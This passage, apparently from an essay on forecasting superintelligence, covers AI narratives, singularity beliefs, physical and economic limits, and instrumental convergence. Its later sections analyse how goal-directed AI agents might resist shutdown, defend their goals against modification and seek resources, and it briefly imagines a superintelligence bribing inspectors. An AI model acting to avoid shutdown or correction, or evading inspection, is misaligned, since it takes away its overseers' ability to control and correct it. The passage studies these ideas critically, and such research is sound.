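In Cave and Dihal's scheme, each hope turns into a corresponding fear when people lose control. The hope for a robot army, for example, becomes a fear if the army stops obeying. This is a useful observation about stories but a poor basis for a list of possible futures. All eight categories concern what happens to humans, so a reader who took them as complete would never ask whether the machines themselves could suffer. They also make losing control look like the main danger, although people could keep perfect control of their machines and use them to oppress one another.

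Fiction also leaves out some futures because they are too hard to write. Campbell told Vinge that nobody could write a story about a superhuman character, and it is still difficult. Most published stories about superintelligence are therefore about minds that a human author could invent and a human audience could follow. Their machines are jealous, proud or lonely, and they explain their plans aloud. Novelists can scarcely avoid anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to things that are not human. Their novels therefore teach a planner more about what makes a good character than about how a superintelligence would behave.

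Geraci compares Moravec's forecasts with the novels of Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow, which feature the same technologies. Moravec expected antisocial software to sell poorly and disappear. In Stross's fiction, selfish machines use uploaded human minds as money, and Doctorow builds a murder mystery around uploading. This difference in mood is little evidence about the future, because novels need conflict. Moravec does give a reason that readers can examine, but it is weak, because people may readily buy software that is antisocial towards others.

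These images reach people who know little about the technology. In a nationally representative British survey reported in *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), 42% of people could give a plausible definition of AI and 25% thought it meant robots. Someone who pictures a robot will probably think of a danger that people can see coming and switch off. But the survey does not show that the picture came from films, and the same people had also come across robots in news reports and advertisements.

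### Progress that nobody can stop

In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams applied the doubling rate of coal output to human thought and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, place Adams at the start of a tradition that runs through Vinge and Kurzweil to company leaders such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft. They call its members transformationalists. Strong transformationalists think AI is certain to transform society, and weak ones, such as Bostrom, think it likely. Skeptics doubt that AI will meet such expectations, or that anyone can predict so far ahead whether it will.

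Kurzweil's version has been the most influential. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but holds that a technology with a steeper curve then takes over, so overall progress stays exponential. He traces this pattern back to the Big Bang and calls the singularity our destiny. Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that overall progress also follows an S-curve, and that we are near its middle.

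The data alone cannot easily settle this. An S-curve with ceiling L has the equation

X(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date at which growth is fastest. Long before t₀ this is almost the same as the exponential L·e^(r(t − t₀)). When the S-curve has reached 5% of its ceiling, it is only 5% below the exponential, which is less than the error in most historical data. People looking at the same early points can therefore expect either a ceiling or none, and their ideas about history may decide which.

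Skeptics also have frames that shape what they expect. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72% of people. Fisher and Severini report that the American figure had reached about 92% and was still rising. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that AI systems trained on human behaviour would not do better than humans at tasks where nobody has good information about the desired outcome. AI systems have since proved theorems that nobody had managed to prove, so imitating people has not limited them to human ability at every task, though Acemoglu's narrower claim may still hold.

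Fisher and Severini suspect that expert surveys reintroduce the singularity story. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and relied on surveys of experts instead. But in the more recent survey, only 31% of those asked replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. If many of them had absorbed the singularity story, their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because averaging doesn't remove errors that people share, as the formula for averages shows.

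If a belief in unstoppable progress biases experts' forecasts, as is reasonable to suspect, their predicted dates should be too early. But the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve its first famous open problem decades later than it did, so too much faith in acceleration does not explain their error.

According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who expects human-level AI soon has to defend three claims: that a mind need not be biological, that history keeps roughly the same pattern over very long periods, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. The last two are unnecessary. Someone can expect human-level AI because current systems are already close to it in many tasks, whatever pattern history has followed since the Big Bang, and steady improvement would get there as surely as exponential improvement.

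Their more important point is that belief in inevitability can make itself true. A simple game shows how. Suppose that two companies would both prefer that neither builds a dangerous machine, but each is afraid of being left behind. Each gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both build, 2 if it builds alone, and 0 if only the other builds. If a company thinks that the other will build with probability p, it expects

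- 2 − p from building
- 3 − 3p from holding back

so it does better to build whenever p is above one half. Two companies that trust each other will hold back, and two that think the machine is inevitable will build it, although the payoffs are the same. A forecast of inevitability is therefore also a move in the game, and a planner has to ask what happens if people believe it.

### Other inheritances

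In Japan, Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots, and workers brought flowers. Geraci explains that in Shinto, sacred power can be present in rocks, trees and manufactured things, so a robot can belong to the present world without that world having to end first. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots share in the Buddha-nature, though he has said no one can be sure they will ever be conscious. Geraci concludes that people can imagine intelligent machines without an apocalyptic story.

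Religion's influence on Japanese attitudes to robots can be overstated. Selma Šabanović, who studies how societies use robots, has shown that Japanese officials, scientists and companies worked hard to make their country a "robot nation". An ageing population and an export industry gave them good reasons to. Religion may have made the idea easier to accept, but nobody has measured how much.

*Imagining AI*, a collection that Cave and Dihal edited in 2023, extends the comparison to many more places, including China, Korea and the Middle East. Each of its 25 chapters covers how one region or culture imagines intelligent machines, according to *New book*, an announcement from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Cave and Dihal argue that Hollywood's stories dominate expectations in the English-speaking West and beyond. In a chapter on Chinese philosophy, Bing Song links a calmer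 attitude towards AI to traditions that do not place humans above the rest of nature, and so give them less of a superior position for machines to take.

Such comparisons show that people can look at similar machines and expect different things, so the evidence alone does not determine what they expect. To learn whose expectations are more accurate, somebody would have to collect dated predictions from people in several traditions and score them, as Tetlock did with political experts. Geraci leaves open which narrative people should adopt. A calm narrative may be pleasant to live with, but it might leave people worse prepared if the danger is real.

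Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a letter setting out Catholic teaching, is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, which defended industrial workers' right to a just wage and to form associations. The date links AI to the factory, as another change in how people live and work that the Church has a duty to judge.

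In Catholic teaching, people have dignity because God made them in his image. That dignity doesn't depend on how well they think, so a machine that thought better would not reduce it. Catholics can use this teaching to judge any future, but not to predict which one will come. The catechism also rejects every claim that people can achieve within history the salvation that the Church expects only beyond it, and a Vatican note of January 2025 called it idolatry to put something people have made in God's place. Catholics therefore have religious reasons to distrust the story that Geraci found in Moravec and Kurzweil. A planner who does not share the faith can still borrow its question of what to protect, but will need other reasons for the answer.

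### A superintelligence that was bound to be good

One well-documented change of mind shows how a frame can supply a single step in an argument. In 1998 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then still a teenager, argued that a superintelligence would find out what is truly good and do it. His case, including a part that he worked out in those years and later described as only supposedly formal, went roughly like this:

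1. If there is a true good, a superintelligence will discover it, since it is better than people at discovering things.
2. Once it has discovered the true good, it will act on it.
3. If there is no true good, nothing anyone does matters, so people can leave that case out of their plans.
4. So people should build a superintelligence as soon as they can.

Stories make it easy to miss the argument's second step, from knowledge to goodness. In the religions that the apocalyptic plot comes from, the all-knowing being is also perfectly good, and wise old characters in novels are usually kind. Anthropomorphism also makes the step easy to miss, because people who learn that they have been cruel often want to stop. But they want to stop because they already cared about cruelty, and the argument gives no reason to think the machine would care about it.

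Bostrom rejected this step the same year in his comment for Hanson's symposium, calling it a mistake to think that a sufficiently intelligent being will revolt and take up some worthy goal. He wrote that such a tendency would at most be a law of human psychology. He found nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the universe into park benches, except that it was hard to see why anyone would build it.

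A chess program scores the possible moves and plays the one with the highest score. If a programmer changes one line so that it plays the lowest, its scores are as accurate as before, but it now uses them to lose. Yudkowsky came to accept that something similar is true of minds in general. A mind is a physical process, so something in it has to turn a conclusion into an action. For any argument that moves one mind to act, somebody could build another mind that understands the argument and does something else. In essays he published in 2008, he traced his old mistake to treating "right" as if it meant "persuasive to every possible mind".

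That also undoes the third step. If no argument persuades every mind, it doesn't follow that nothing matters, because people can still care whether they live or die. Let p be the probability that a superintelligence would find the good and follow it, G what people gain if it does, and L what they lose if it does not. Yudkowsky had in effect set L to zero, which makes building worthwhile for any p at all. With L back in, the expected value of building is

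p·G − (1 − p)·L

which is negative whenever p is below L/(G + L). If the loss is nine times the gain, p has to be above 90%.

Yudkowsky reversed his advice after this correction. By 2001 he had published a long proposal on how to give an AI friendly goals, and he later became one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence quickly. His argument does not settle the philosophical question, since followers of Kant still hold that a fully rational being would act morally. But they give reasons for linking rationality to morality, a link the young Yudkowsky had mostly taken for granted.

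### When a prediction sounds like a prophecy

A prediction's resemblance to a religious one is not evidence for or against it. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. In 1965 two radio astronomers reported a faint glow of microwaves from every direction of the sky, which a hot, dense early universe would have left behind. Most of the doubters then accepted the theory.

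In 2010, Geraci wanted the religious content of popular science brought into the open, whether or not its predictions were accurate. In *Engineering Prophecies*, an essay from about 2018, he went further and wrote that the predictions' resemblance to apocalyptic visions calls them into question, since no such vision has yet come true. He granted that Moravec and Kurzweil had measurable progress to point to, unlike the ancient visionaries. But he thought exponential growth could not last, and that Moravec's vision looked little closer than it had in the 1980s. To show how far off it remained, he cited Google's software for suggesting short replies to emails.

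Eight years later, half of that judgement looks wrong. Machines now do mathematical work that experts need weeks to follow, but nobody has copied a human mind into a computer or brought back the dead. Geraci's comparison with religion covered all of these predictions together because Moravec and Kurzweil had presented them as one story. A planner does better to ask for separate evidence for each prediction, much as Yudkowsky recommends for the details of a scenario.

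A claim's origin matters to someone who relies on other people's opinions. If a story promises eternal life, many people will believe it whether or not it is true, so the number of believers is weak evidence. The same is true of a story frightening enough to make a popular film. But a good argument for the same conclusion is still good, even if it attracts people who would have believed the conclusion anyway.

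A more useful test is whether the prediction would change if the evidence did. Adams's prediction meets this test because he gave a date, which has now passed. Modis's forecast of internet use visibly failed. Kurzweil's dates can also prove wrong, but his general law is much harder to disprove, because he can explain any slowdown by saying that the next S-curve has yet to begin. No discovery about computers could disprove Brin's reason for expecting a singularity, which was that the alternative would be awful.

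A frame can also be judged by whether it prompts inquiry or ends it. "It is our destiny" and "it's just a religion" both leave a planner with nothing to find out. Moravec's remark about antisocial software leads to questions about who buys software and who gets hurt by it. Even a story of revolt can prompt inquiry, if it makes somebody ask how a machine might come to have a motive for revolting and they are open to the answer that it wouldn't. The same questions are worth asking about more respectable frames, including the standard economic models that rest on an unstated assumption that people will still own the machines.

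## What do physics and economics still rule out?

Some statements about the future are true whichever scenario people believe. A superintelligence could not send a signal faster than light or get more energy out of a battery than the battery holds. Economic constraints, such as a ceiling on wages, are tighter but depend on more assumptions.

### Limits that bind any mind

No message can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) notes that even light takes almost an hour to go round a circle the size of the Earth's orbit. A mind spread that widely could not think quickly as a whole, however fast its parts were. If a colony 1,000 light-years away broke its founders' rules, the founders would learn of it 1,000 years later, and their answer would take at least another 1,000 years to arrive. Any rules for the colony would therefore have to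 travel with the first ships. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, add that the distant parts of a civilisation spanning many galaxies will eventually lose all contact.

Energy is conserved, so a machine can convert it but cannot create it. Computing uses energy, and in 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that one step in it has a minimum price. Erasing a bit, a single 0 or 1, must release heat of at least

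E = k·T·ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, a warm room, this comes to about 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules.

Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, explains why erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy. The laws of physics never turn two different states of the world into the same state. Erasing a bit seems to do exactly that, since a memory that held either 0 or 1 ends up holding 0. The difference must therefore survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of nearby atoms, which is heat. One critic, Orly Shenker, described a gear that would push a key back to the middle from either side with a single turn, apparently without this minimum energy. Bennett replies that the gear's teeth need a little play. When the two paths join, the key has twice as much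 room to move, and confining it again takes work. He regards this minimum as close to a restatement of the second law of thermodynamics, so anyone who beat it could also build a perpetual motion machine.

The Sun gives out about 3.8×10²⁶ watts. A civilisation could in principle catch all of it with a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors around the star. Dividing by Landauer's bound gives the most bits it could erase in a second at 300 K:

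3.8×10²⁶ / 2.9×10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.3×10⁴⁷

*Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) treats the radiated heat more exactly and lowers the energy needed per operation by a quarter, which hardly matters for so rough a figure. Today's machines use far more energy than the bound requires. Gurses (2026) reports in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* that a switch in a fast chip used about 6.5×10⁻¹⁶ joules in 2023, more than 200,000 times the minimum.

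The ceiling depends on temperature, because a colder computer uses less energy for each erasure. But a colder sphere has to be larger to get rid of the same heat, and *Dyson Spheres* calculates that doubling the rate takes 16 times as much material. At about 4 K, the lowest practical temperature, the ceiling rises to 10⁴⁹.

Landauer's bound also depends on the computer erasing information. Bennett helped to show that a computer can avoid erasure by keeping all its intermediate results, copying out the answer, and then running the calculation backwards to clear its memory. Such a reversible computer can use as little energy per step as you like if it runs slowly enough. Sandberg and colleagues point out that it would still need energy to prepare blank memory and correct errors. So for reversible computers, Landauer's bound limits how many errors they can correct rather than directly limiting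 how much they can compute.

*Computational capacity of the universe* describes a limit that applies even to reversible computers. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A kilogram of matter, counting all its mass as energy, could perform at most 5×10⁵⁰ operations a second. That is about 4,000 times the number of bit erasures the whole Sun could power each second at 300 K, so this limit rules out very little that anyone would plan for.

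People can also agree on a physical limit and disagree about what a civilisation would do because of it. Sandberg and colleagues used Landauer's bound to argue that advanced civilisations might sleep until the universe is colder, because the same energy would then allow up to 10³⁰ times as much computing. In 2019 Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel accepted the bound but replied that a computer gains nothing by waiting, because it can pass its disorder to other matter at any time instead of to the cold sky.

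### When rapid growth has to stop

The world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, up 1.7% on the year before, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That is a steady rate of roughly 2×10¹³ watts. Suppose that a superintelligent economy increased it by 30% a year. It would reach the Sun's whole output after

t = ln(3.8×10²⁶ / 2×10¹³) / ln 1.3 ≈ 117 years

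The starting figure has little effect on the answer. If today's energy use were ten times higher, the date would come only nine years sooner. The growth rate matters much more. At 1.7% a year, it would take about 1,800 years.

After 117 years the growth must end or expand beyond the solar system, and expanding would not sustain it for long. Even if ships spread out in every direction at the speed of light, the volume they reached after t years would grow only as t³. Its yearly growth rate would be about 3/t, which is 3% after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years.

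Even if somebody learned to turn the entire mass of the Sun into energy, energy use growing at 30% a year would exhaust it after about 227 years. By E = mc², the Sun's mass would yield about 1.8×10⁴⁷ joules. This calculation assumes total conversion because a limit based only on known energy sources can be far too low. In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had almost certainly not shone for as long as 500 million years, but it has shone for about 4.6 billion. He was right that energy is conserved, but he didn't know about nuclear fusion.

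If all this industry stayed on Earth, heat would stop its growth much sooner. The Earth absorbs about 1.2×10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Solar panels on the ground could never supply more than that, and energy use growing 30% a year would reach that limit in 33 years. Fusion plants could supply more, but the Earth would have to radiate their heat into space. Gurses calculates that a radiator with the Earth's surface area would run at 769 K, hot enough to melt lead, if it had to shed both the sunlight and another 10¹⁹ watts. Energy use would reach 10¹⁹ watts after 50 years at the same growth rate.

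None of this shows when economic growth will end, because people might come to value things that need less energy, and computing could become more efficient. Closing the gap between today's switches and Landauer's bound would allow about 47 years of 30% annual growth in computing with no extra energy, and reversible computers might go further. But a forecast of 30% annual growth in energy use for the next three centuries is wrong, no matter who or what is in charge. Under the strongest version of the unpredictability thesis, nobody can know even that this forecast is wrong.

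### How far ahead could a superintelligence see?

Physics also limits what the stronger mind can foresee. In a chaotic system, a small difference at the start grows exponentially. If a forecaster measures the start with an error ε, and errors grow by a factor of e^λ per unit of time, then the error reaches some intolerable size δ after

T = (1/λ)·ln(δ/ε)

In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) calls T the prediction horizon. It grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. If errors double every two days, each thousandfold improvement in precision adds only about 20 days to the horizon, because it offsets about ten doublings.

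*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) shows how small errors limit forecasts, using a simple rule: square a number, subtract 1.9, and repeat. With a starting value of 0.5, an error of one part in ten billion ruins the forecast after 49 steps. Making the error a million times smaller extends the forecast to only 74 steps.

Weather is even harder to predict. Meteorologists cited in the paper think that local forecasts can never reach beyond about 15 or 16 days, however good the measurements are. Errors in small eddies double faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the last. If the first improvement adds five days and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain will never reach ten days.

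*Limits of the Technological Singularity* draws a much stronger conclusion, that superintelligences may be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning, and so are unlikely to far outperform us. This doesn't follow, because an agent that can keep observing and correcting doesn't need to see far ahead. A cyclist stays upright without predicting every wobble, and in 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed nudges can keep a chaotic system on a chosen course. Many important tasks, such as designing a drug or proving a theorem, also don't require long forecasts of a chaotic system.

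The paper's own chess experiment also counts against it. Once the program Stockfish was searching about half a million positions, doubling the number changed its move only about 5% of the time. But small advantages add up when an agent can use them repeatedly. By the paper's estimate, a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of games.

Ganguly also argues that no agent can work out its own prediction horizon for every chaotic system. Like other results based on the halting problem, this doesn't rule out finding the horizon for particular systems. Anyone can find it for the squaring rule, for example, by trying the rule out.

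People can use chaos to make some of their choices unpredictable to a superintelligence. Suppose inspectors choose which data centre to visit by drawing balls from a well-shaken drum. A superintelligence that cannot watch the drum or tamper with it cannot predict the draw, because the path of each ball depends on tiny details of every collision. It could still prepare for an inspection on any day, or bribe the inspector.

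### Wages when computers can do all the work

Economic constraints come from scarcity, which physics guarantees will continue in some form. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what happens to wages once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, which he defines as knowing how to do any useful work with computing power, or "compute". He divides the economy into kinds of work. The amount of work of kind i that gets done is

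X_i = L_i + Q_i/α_i

where L_i is the number of people doing it, Q_i is the compute assigned to it, and α_i is the compute it takes to replace one person. If α_i is 10¹⁷ calculations a second, a computer ten times as fast does the work of ten people.

Restrepo starts from the premises that α_i becomes finite for every kind of work and that total compute, Q, keeps growing without limit. The first premise includes physical work, which computers do through robots, and care work, where he thinks enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He asks whether parents would refuse a far better diagnosis for a sick child because a machine made it. He also assumes that doubling every kind of work doubles output, that competitive markets pay everyone what they add to output, and, for most of his results, that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources.

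He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, such as producing food or energy. Other work, perhaps handicrafts or hospitality, is supplementary. Computers must eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If people did all the farming while computers did everything else, the food supply would stay fixed as the rest of the economy grew, and food would become so expensive that automating farming would be profitable too.

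The rest is easiest to follow if every kind of work is a bottleneck:

1. Computers now do some of every kind of work, so each person who works frees the compute that would otherwise have done the job.
2. A person is most valuable in whichever job they can do that takes the most compute to replace. Call that amount c.
3. Add up c for all workers and call the total H. The workforce is then equivalent to H extra units of compute, and because doubling all inputs doubles output, total output is Y = A·(Q + H), where A is what one more unit of compute produces.
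4. One more worker adds A·c to output, so the wage is A·c, the cost of the compute that could replace that worker.
5. Labour's share of income is A·H divided by A·(Q + H), which is H/(Q + H). As Q grows, this approaches zero.

Estimates of the human brain's computing power run from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second. If c is 10¹⁷ and there are four billion workers, H is 4×10²⁶. Workers receive half of all income when computers reach the same total, and about 1% when computers have a hundred times as much. Output is then about 50 times larger than when workers received half, but the wage is the same.

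In supplementary work that computers don't do, people earn less than A·c, since employers would automate the work if they had to pay more. The transition may also be rough. Wages change gradually if compute is scarce, but a worker's wage drops at once if a new algorithm makes their last remaining task automatable.

Restrepo cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ calculations a second. By Landauer's bound, running that many at 300 K would take the output of more than seven million Suns, even if each calculation erased only one bit. Reaching 10⁵⁴ would therefore require reversible computing, extreme cold or a large piece of the galaxy, and compute cannot grow without limit. This limit doesn't affect the conclusion about labour's share, which only requires compute to become much larger than H. The Sun alone could power far more than that.

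Restrepo also argues that, in this model, workers as a group cannot end up earning less than they did before AGI. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, produce things the old way and earn the old wages. He admits that this argument fails if production also needs land or energy, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for those resources. But he says that total income from wages, land and other such resources would still rise, and that people own the land just as they own their labour.

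When he adds scientific research to the model, output grows at compute's growth rate times (1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With compute growing 20% a year and β equal to 2, output grows 30% a year, which is very fast, but output never becomes infinite. This result is less secure because the model assumes compute grows at a steady rate. A richer economy might build computers faster and faster.

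### Who buys, who chooses and who owns

In February 2026, the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit argued that most economic models of a world after AGI are misleading. He thinks their mathematics is usually right but that they rely on faulty assumptions so familiar that nobody writes them down. His examples were papers by economists other than Restrepo, but his argument applies to Restrepo's work too.

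Economic models assume that consumers are human. If AI systems own capital and have goals of their own, they may spend money on themselves. The models also assume that people have fairly stable preferences and pursue their own interests. Kulveit compares people among far more capable machines to a five-year-old whose parents can usually change what she wants, sometimes just by telling her something she didn't know. Finally, the models assume that somebody enforces property rights. Ownership is often a record in a database that counts only because a state is willing and able to act on it.

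Kulveit also calculates that if an analysis depends on ten such assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, all ten hold in only 0.6% of cases. That would severely undermine a conclusion that needed all ten, but a model usually has several conclusions, and some need very few of the assumptions.

One economist who read Kulveit's essay agreed with it and complained that journals reject papers with unfamiliar assumptions. Another reader objected that the best-known predictions, very fast growth and a shrinking share for labour, don't seem to depend on who consumes or how people form their preferences. Some economists accept that an economy could run with machines as its only customers, but don't think anyone should want that.

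In *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham defends using standard economic models, which can predict growth far faster than today's. He treats AGI as extra workers, starting with the equivalent of 100 million people and doubling every year. In a textbook model where labour earns two thirds of income, doubling the workforce multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or about 1.6, before anyone builds more factories. Soon afterwards, he expects output to double roughly every year, until land, energy or minerals run short.

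Cunningham also considers people who want a human teacher or therapist even when a machine does the job as well. That preference could leave more income with workers, but it would not slow the production of everything else. He doubts that it is strong, since for 200 years people have swapped local tailors and musicians for factory clothes and recordings. John Horton, another economist, is less confident about this kind of forecasting, because many of the best post-war economists misjudged where the Soviet Union was heading.

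Dropping the three assumptions one at a time shows which of Restrepo's conclusions need them:

| Restrepo's conclusion | If machines are consumers too | If machines can change what people want | If nobody enforces people's property rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output grows with compute | Holds, if output includes what machines buy | Holds, but people may get less good from it | Depends on whether those who seize the compute keep adding to it |
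| A worker earns no more than the replacement compute costs | Holds | Holds, unless people come to insist on human workers | Holds, but workers may get far less |
| Labour's share of income approaches zero | Holds | Holds, with the same exception | Holds |
| Workers as a group earn at least as much as before | May fail if machines outbid people for land and energy | Holds in money, but people may spend it on things that harm them | May fail |
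| People as a whole become richer | May fail if machines own the compute | Holds in money, but richer people may be worse off | May fail |

The ceiling on wages still holds because it assumes only that buyers prefer to pay less, which can be true of machines as well as people. The guarantee that workers won't lose requires much more. A zone without AGI can be a refuge only if someone stops others from taking its land, and agents with many different goals may have reason to want that land.

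Restrepo's warnings are therefore more convincing than his reassurances, which gives people a reason to care about compute ownership before their labour loses its bargaining power. He suggests taxing compute owners to pay everyone an income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns. Both proposals work only if a government can still collect from the owners.

### Secure limits and tight ones

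Physical limits are well established but rule out little. The Sun's output is about 19 trillion times the power people use today, which leaves room for a flourishing civilisation, a tyranny or a solar system full of machines and no people. Economic limits rule out much more. If a computer can do a lawyer's work for two dollars an hour, then in Restrepo's model the lawyer will also earn about two dollars an hour. But a law allowing only humans to argue in court could keep the fee at 200 dollars an hour.

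The contrast between physics and economics comes more from the number of assumptions than from the subject. Economics also has some very secure limits. Nobody can consume goods that do not exist, under any system of property, but a planner can learn almost nothing from this about who will go hungry. Physical limits likewise become tighter with more assumptions. Energy use can grow by 30% a year for 227 years if people can turn the whole Sun into energy, for 117 years if they rely on sunlight, and for only 33 years if all their solar panels are on Earth. A planner who relies on the 33-year figure has to keep checking that nobody has started building panels in space.

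## What follows if the future is shaped by minds that pursue goals?

Physics allows almost any kind of society, so what happens within its limits will depend on what the most capable minds try to achieve. In this literature, a machine has a goal if it picks actions according to how well they bring about some outcome, whether or not it feels anything. People can predict that a chess program will win because they know its goal, but they may not know a superintelligence's goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals (the things they pursue for their own sake) will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. If the claim is true, people can predict some of what a superintelligence will do without knowing its final goal.

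### Different goals, the same means

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems of any design will try to improve themselves, protect themselves and gather resources unless their designers take specific steps to prevent it. His *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) argues the self-protection point with the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot should try to stay on, because it plays no chess while it is off. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot would resist anyone who tried to add draughts to its goals, because it would then play less chess.

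Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, finds the word "drive" misleading. People have no drive to fill in tax returns, but most do it because failing to would get in the way of other things they want. He lists five means that most goals would give an agent reason to seek:

- Survival, because an agent that still exists later can keep working towards its goal. A program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive.
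- Keeping its present goals, because an agent with new goals would stop working towards the old ones. It might still change them to convince a partner that it will honour a deal.
- Better thinking and more information, unless they cost more than they are worth or the agent can get good advice from somebody else.
- Better technology, which produces more of what the agent is after from the same materials.
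- Resources such as matter and energy. Even an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips could use more of them to check its count again and again, if it had nothing better to do.

Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent has a final goal that concerns the future, and is good at finding means to it.
2. Certain means make success more likely for most such goals.
3. Getting these means costs the agent less than they are worth to it.
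4. Nothing else the agent values rules them out.
5. So the agent will probably pursue them.

We don't need to know the final goal, because the second premise applies to most goals. A machine that calculates digits of π and a machine that makes paperclips have unrelated goals, but both could use more electricity. The prediction is also limited to the means. Bostrom stresses that a superintelligence might gather energy in ways nobody has thought of, perhaps using undiscovered physics.

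His short statement of the thesis goes straight from the second premise to the conclusion, and most critics attack that step. The second premise also has a gap because, as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If promoting a goal means making success more likely, the account must also specify which alternative to compare against. A second computer helps an agent that would otherwise have only one, but does nothing for an agent that would otherwise have borrowed a better one.

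### Intelligence does not settle the goal

Bostrom's companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. If he is right, even a highly intelligent agent might not care about people, so its interest in resources could be a cause for concern.

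Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be brilliant at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays. The thesis has a few exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

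Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. This claim, like Bostrom's, is about what is possible. It contradicts the young Yudkowsky's assumption that a superintelligence is bound to be good, but it doesn't show that an unkind one is likely, since that depends on how people build it.

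The thesis also poses a problem for instrumental convergence. If a superintelligence could have any goal, it could aim to switch itself off as soon as possible, and then it would have no use for survival or resources. Defenders of convergence therefore have to show that such goals are rare.

### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove it. A simplified case shows how their theorem works. Suppose that an agent faces two doors. Behind the left door is a single end state, in which the agent is off for good. Behind the right door, the agent can choose any of three end states and stay there. Nobody knows its goal, so we draw a reward for each of the four end states at random, independently and from the same distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so

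P(the best end state is behind the right door) = 3/4

An agent that cares about the long run will go right three times in four. With n end states behind the right door, the chance that it goes right is n/(n + 1), or about 99.9% when n = 1,000.

Turner and colleagues did not need to assume random rewards, because they took any set of rewards and counted the ways of assigning them to the states. Four different rewards can be assigned to four end states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest reward behind the right door. Their general theorem guarantees only that at least half of the assignments favour the larger set of end states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this to at least three quarters for avoiding shutdown in their small example environment. Turner and colleagues also discuss the video game Pac-Man, where a player who dies can only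 look at the final screen. Most ways of rewarding the game's states favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the real scoring.

The result holds only if the agent is patient. If it cares only about its next step, it compares being off with standing just inside the right door and is equally likely to prefer either.

It also depends on the agent being able to choose, because the extra end states make going right more likely only if the agent can pick the best of them. Suppose a die roll picks the end state behind the right door instead. The agent then compares one random reward with the average of three. If high and low rewards are equally likely, the average is equally likely to be above or below the single reward, so the chance of going right falls to one half.

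Turner and colleagues call this ability power. They measure the power of a position by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. If the rewards of end states are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of n averages n/(n + 1), so an agent that can reach one end state can expect 0.5, and an agent that can reach nine can expect 0.9. This definition does not involve other people. They suspected that such agents would also gather resources at others' expense, but did not prove it. Their theorems cover agents that act perfectly in a finite world, and they note that even superhuman systems rarely act perfectly.

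### How weak the tendency may be

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also supposed that a superintelligence's goals are random, and asked what it would probably do. If it makes a single choice between two actions, with no choices to follow, its goals are as likely to favour one as the other, whatever the actions are. This is the case of the doors and the die in general form. Gallow found only three biases:

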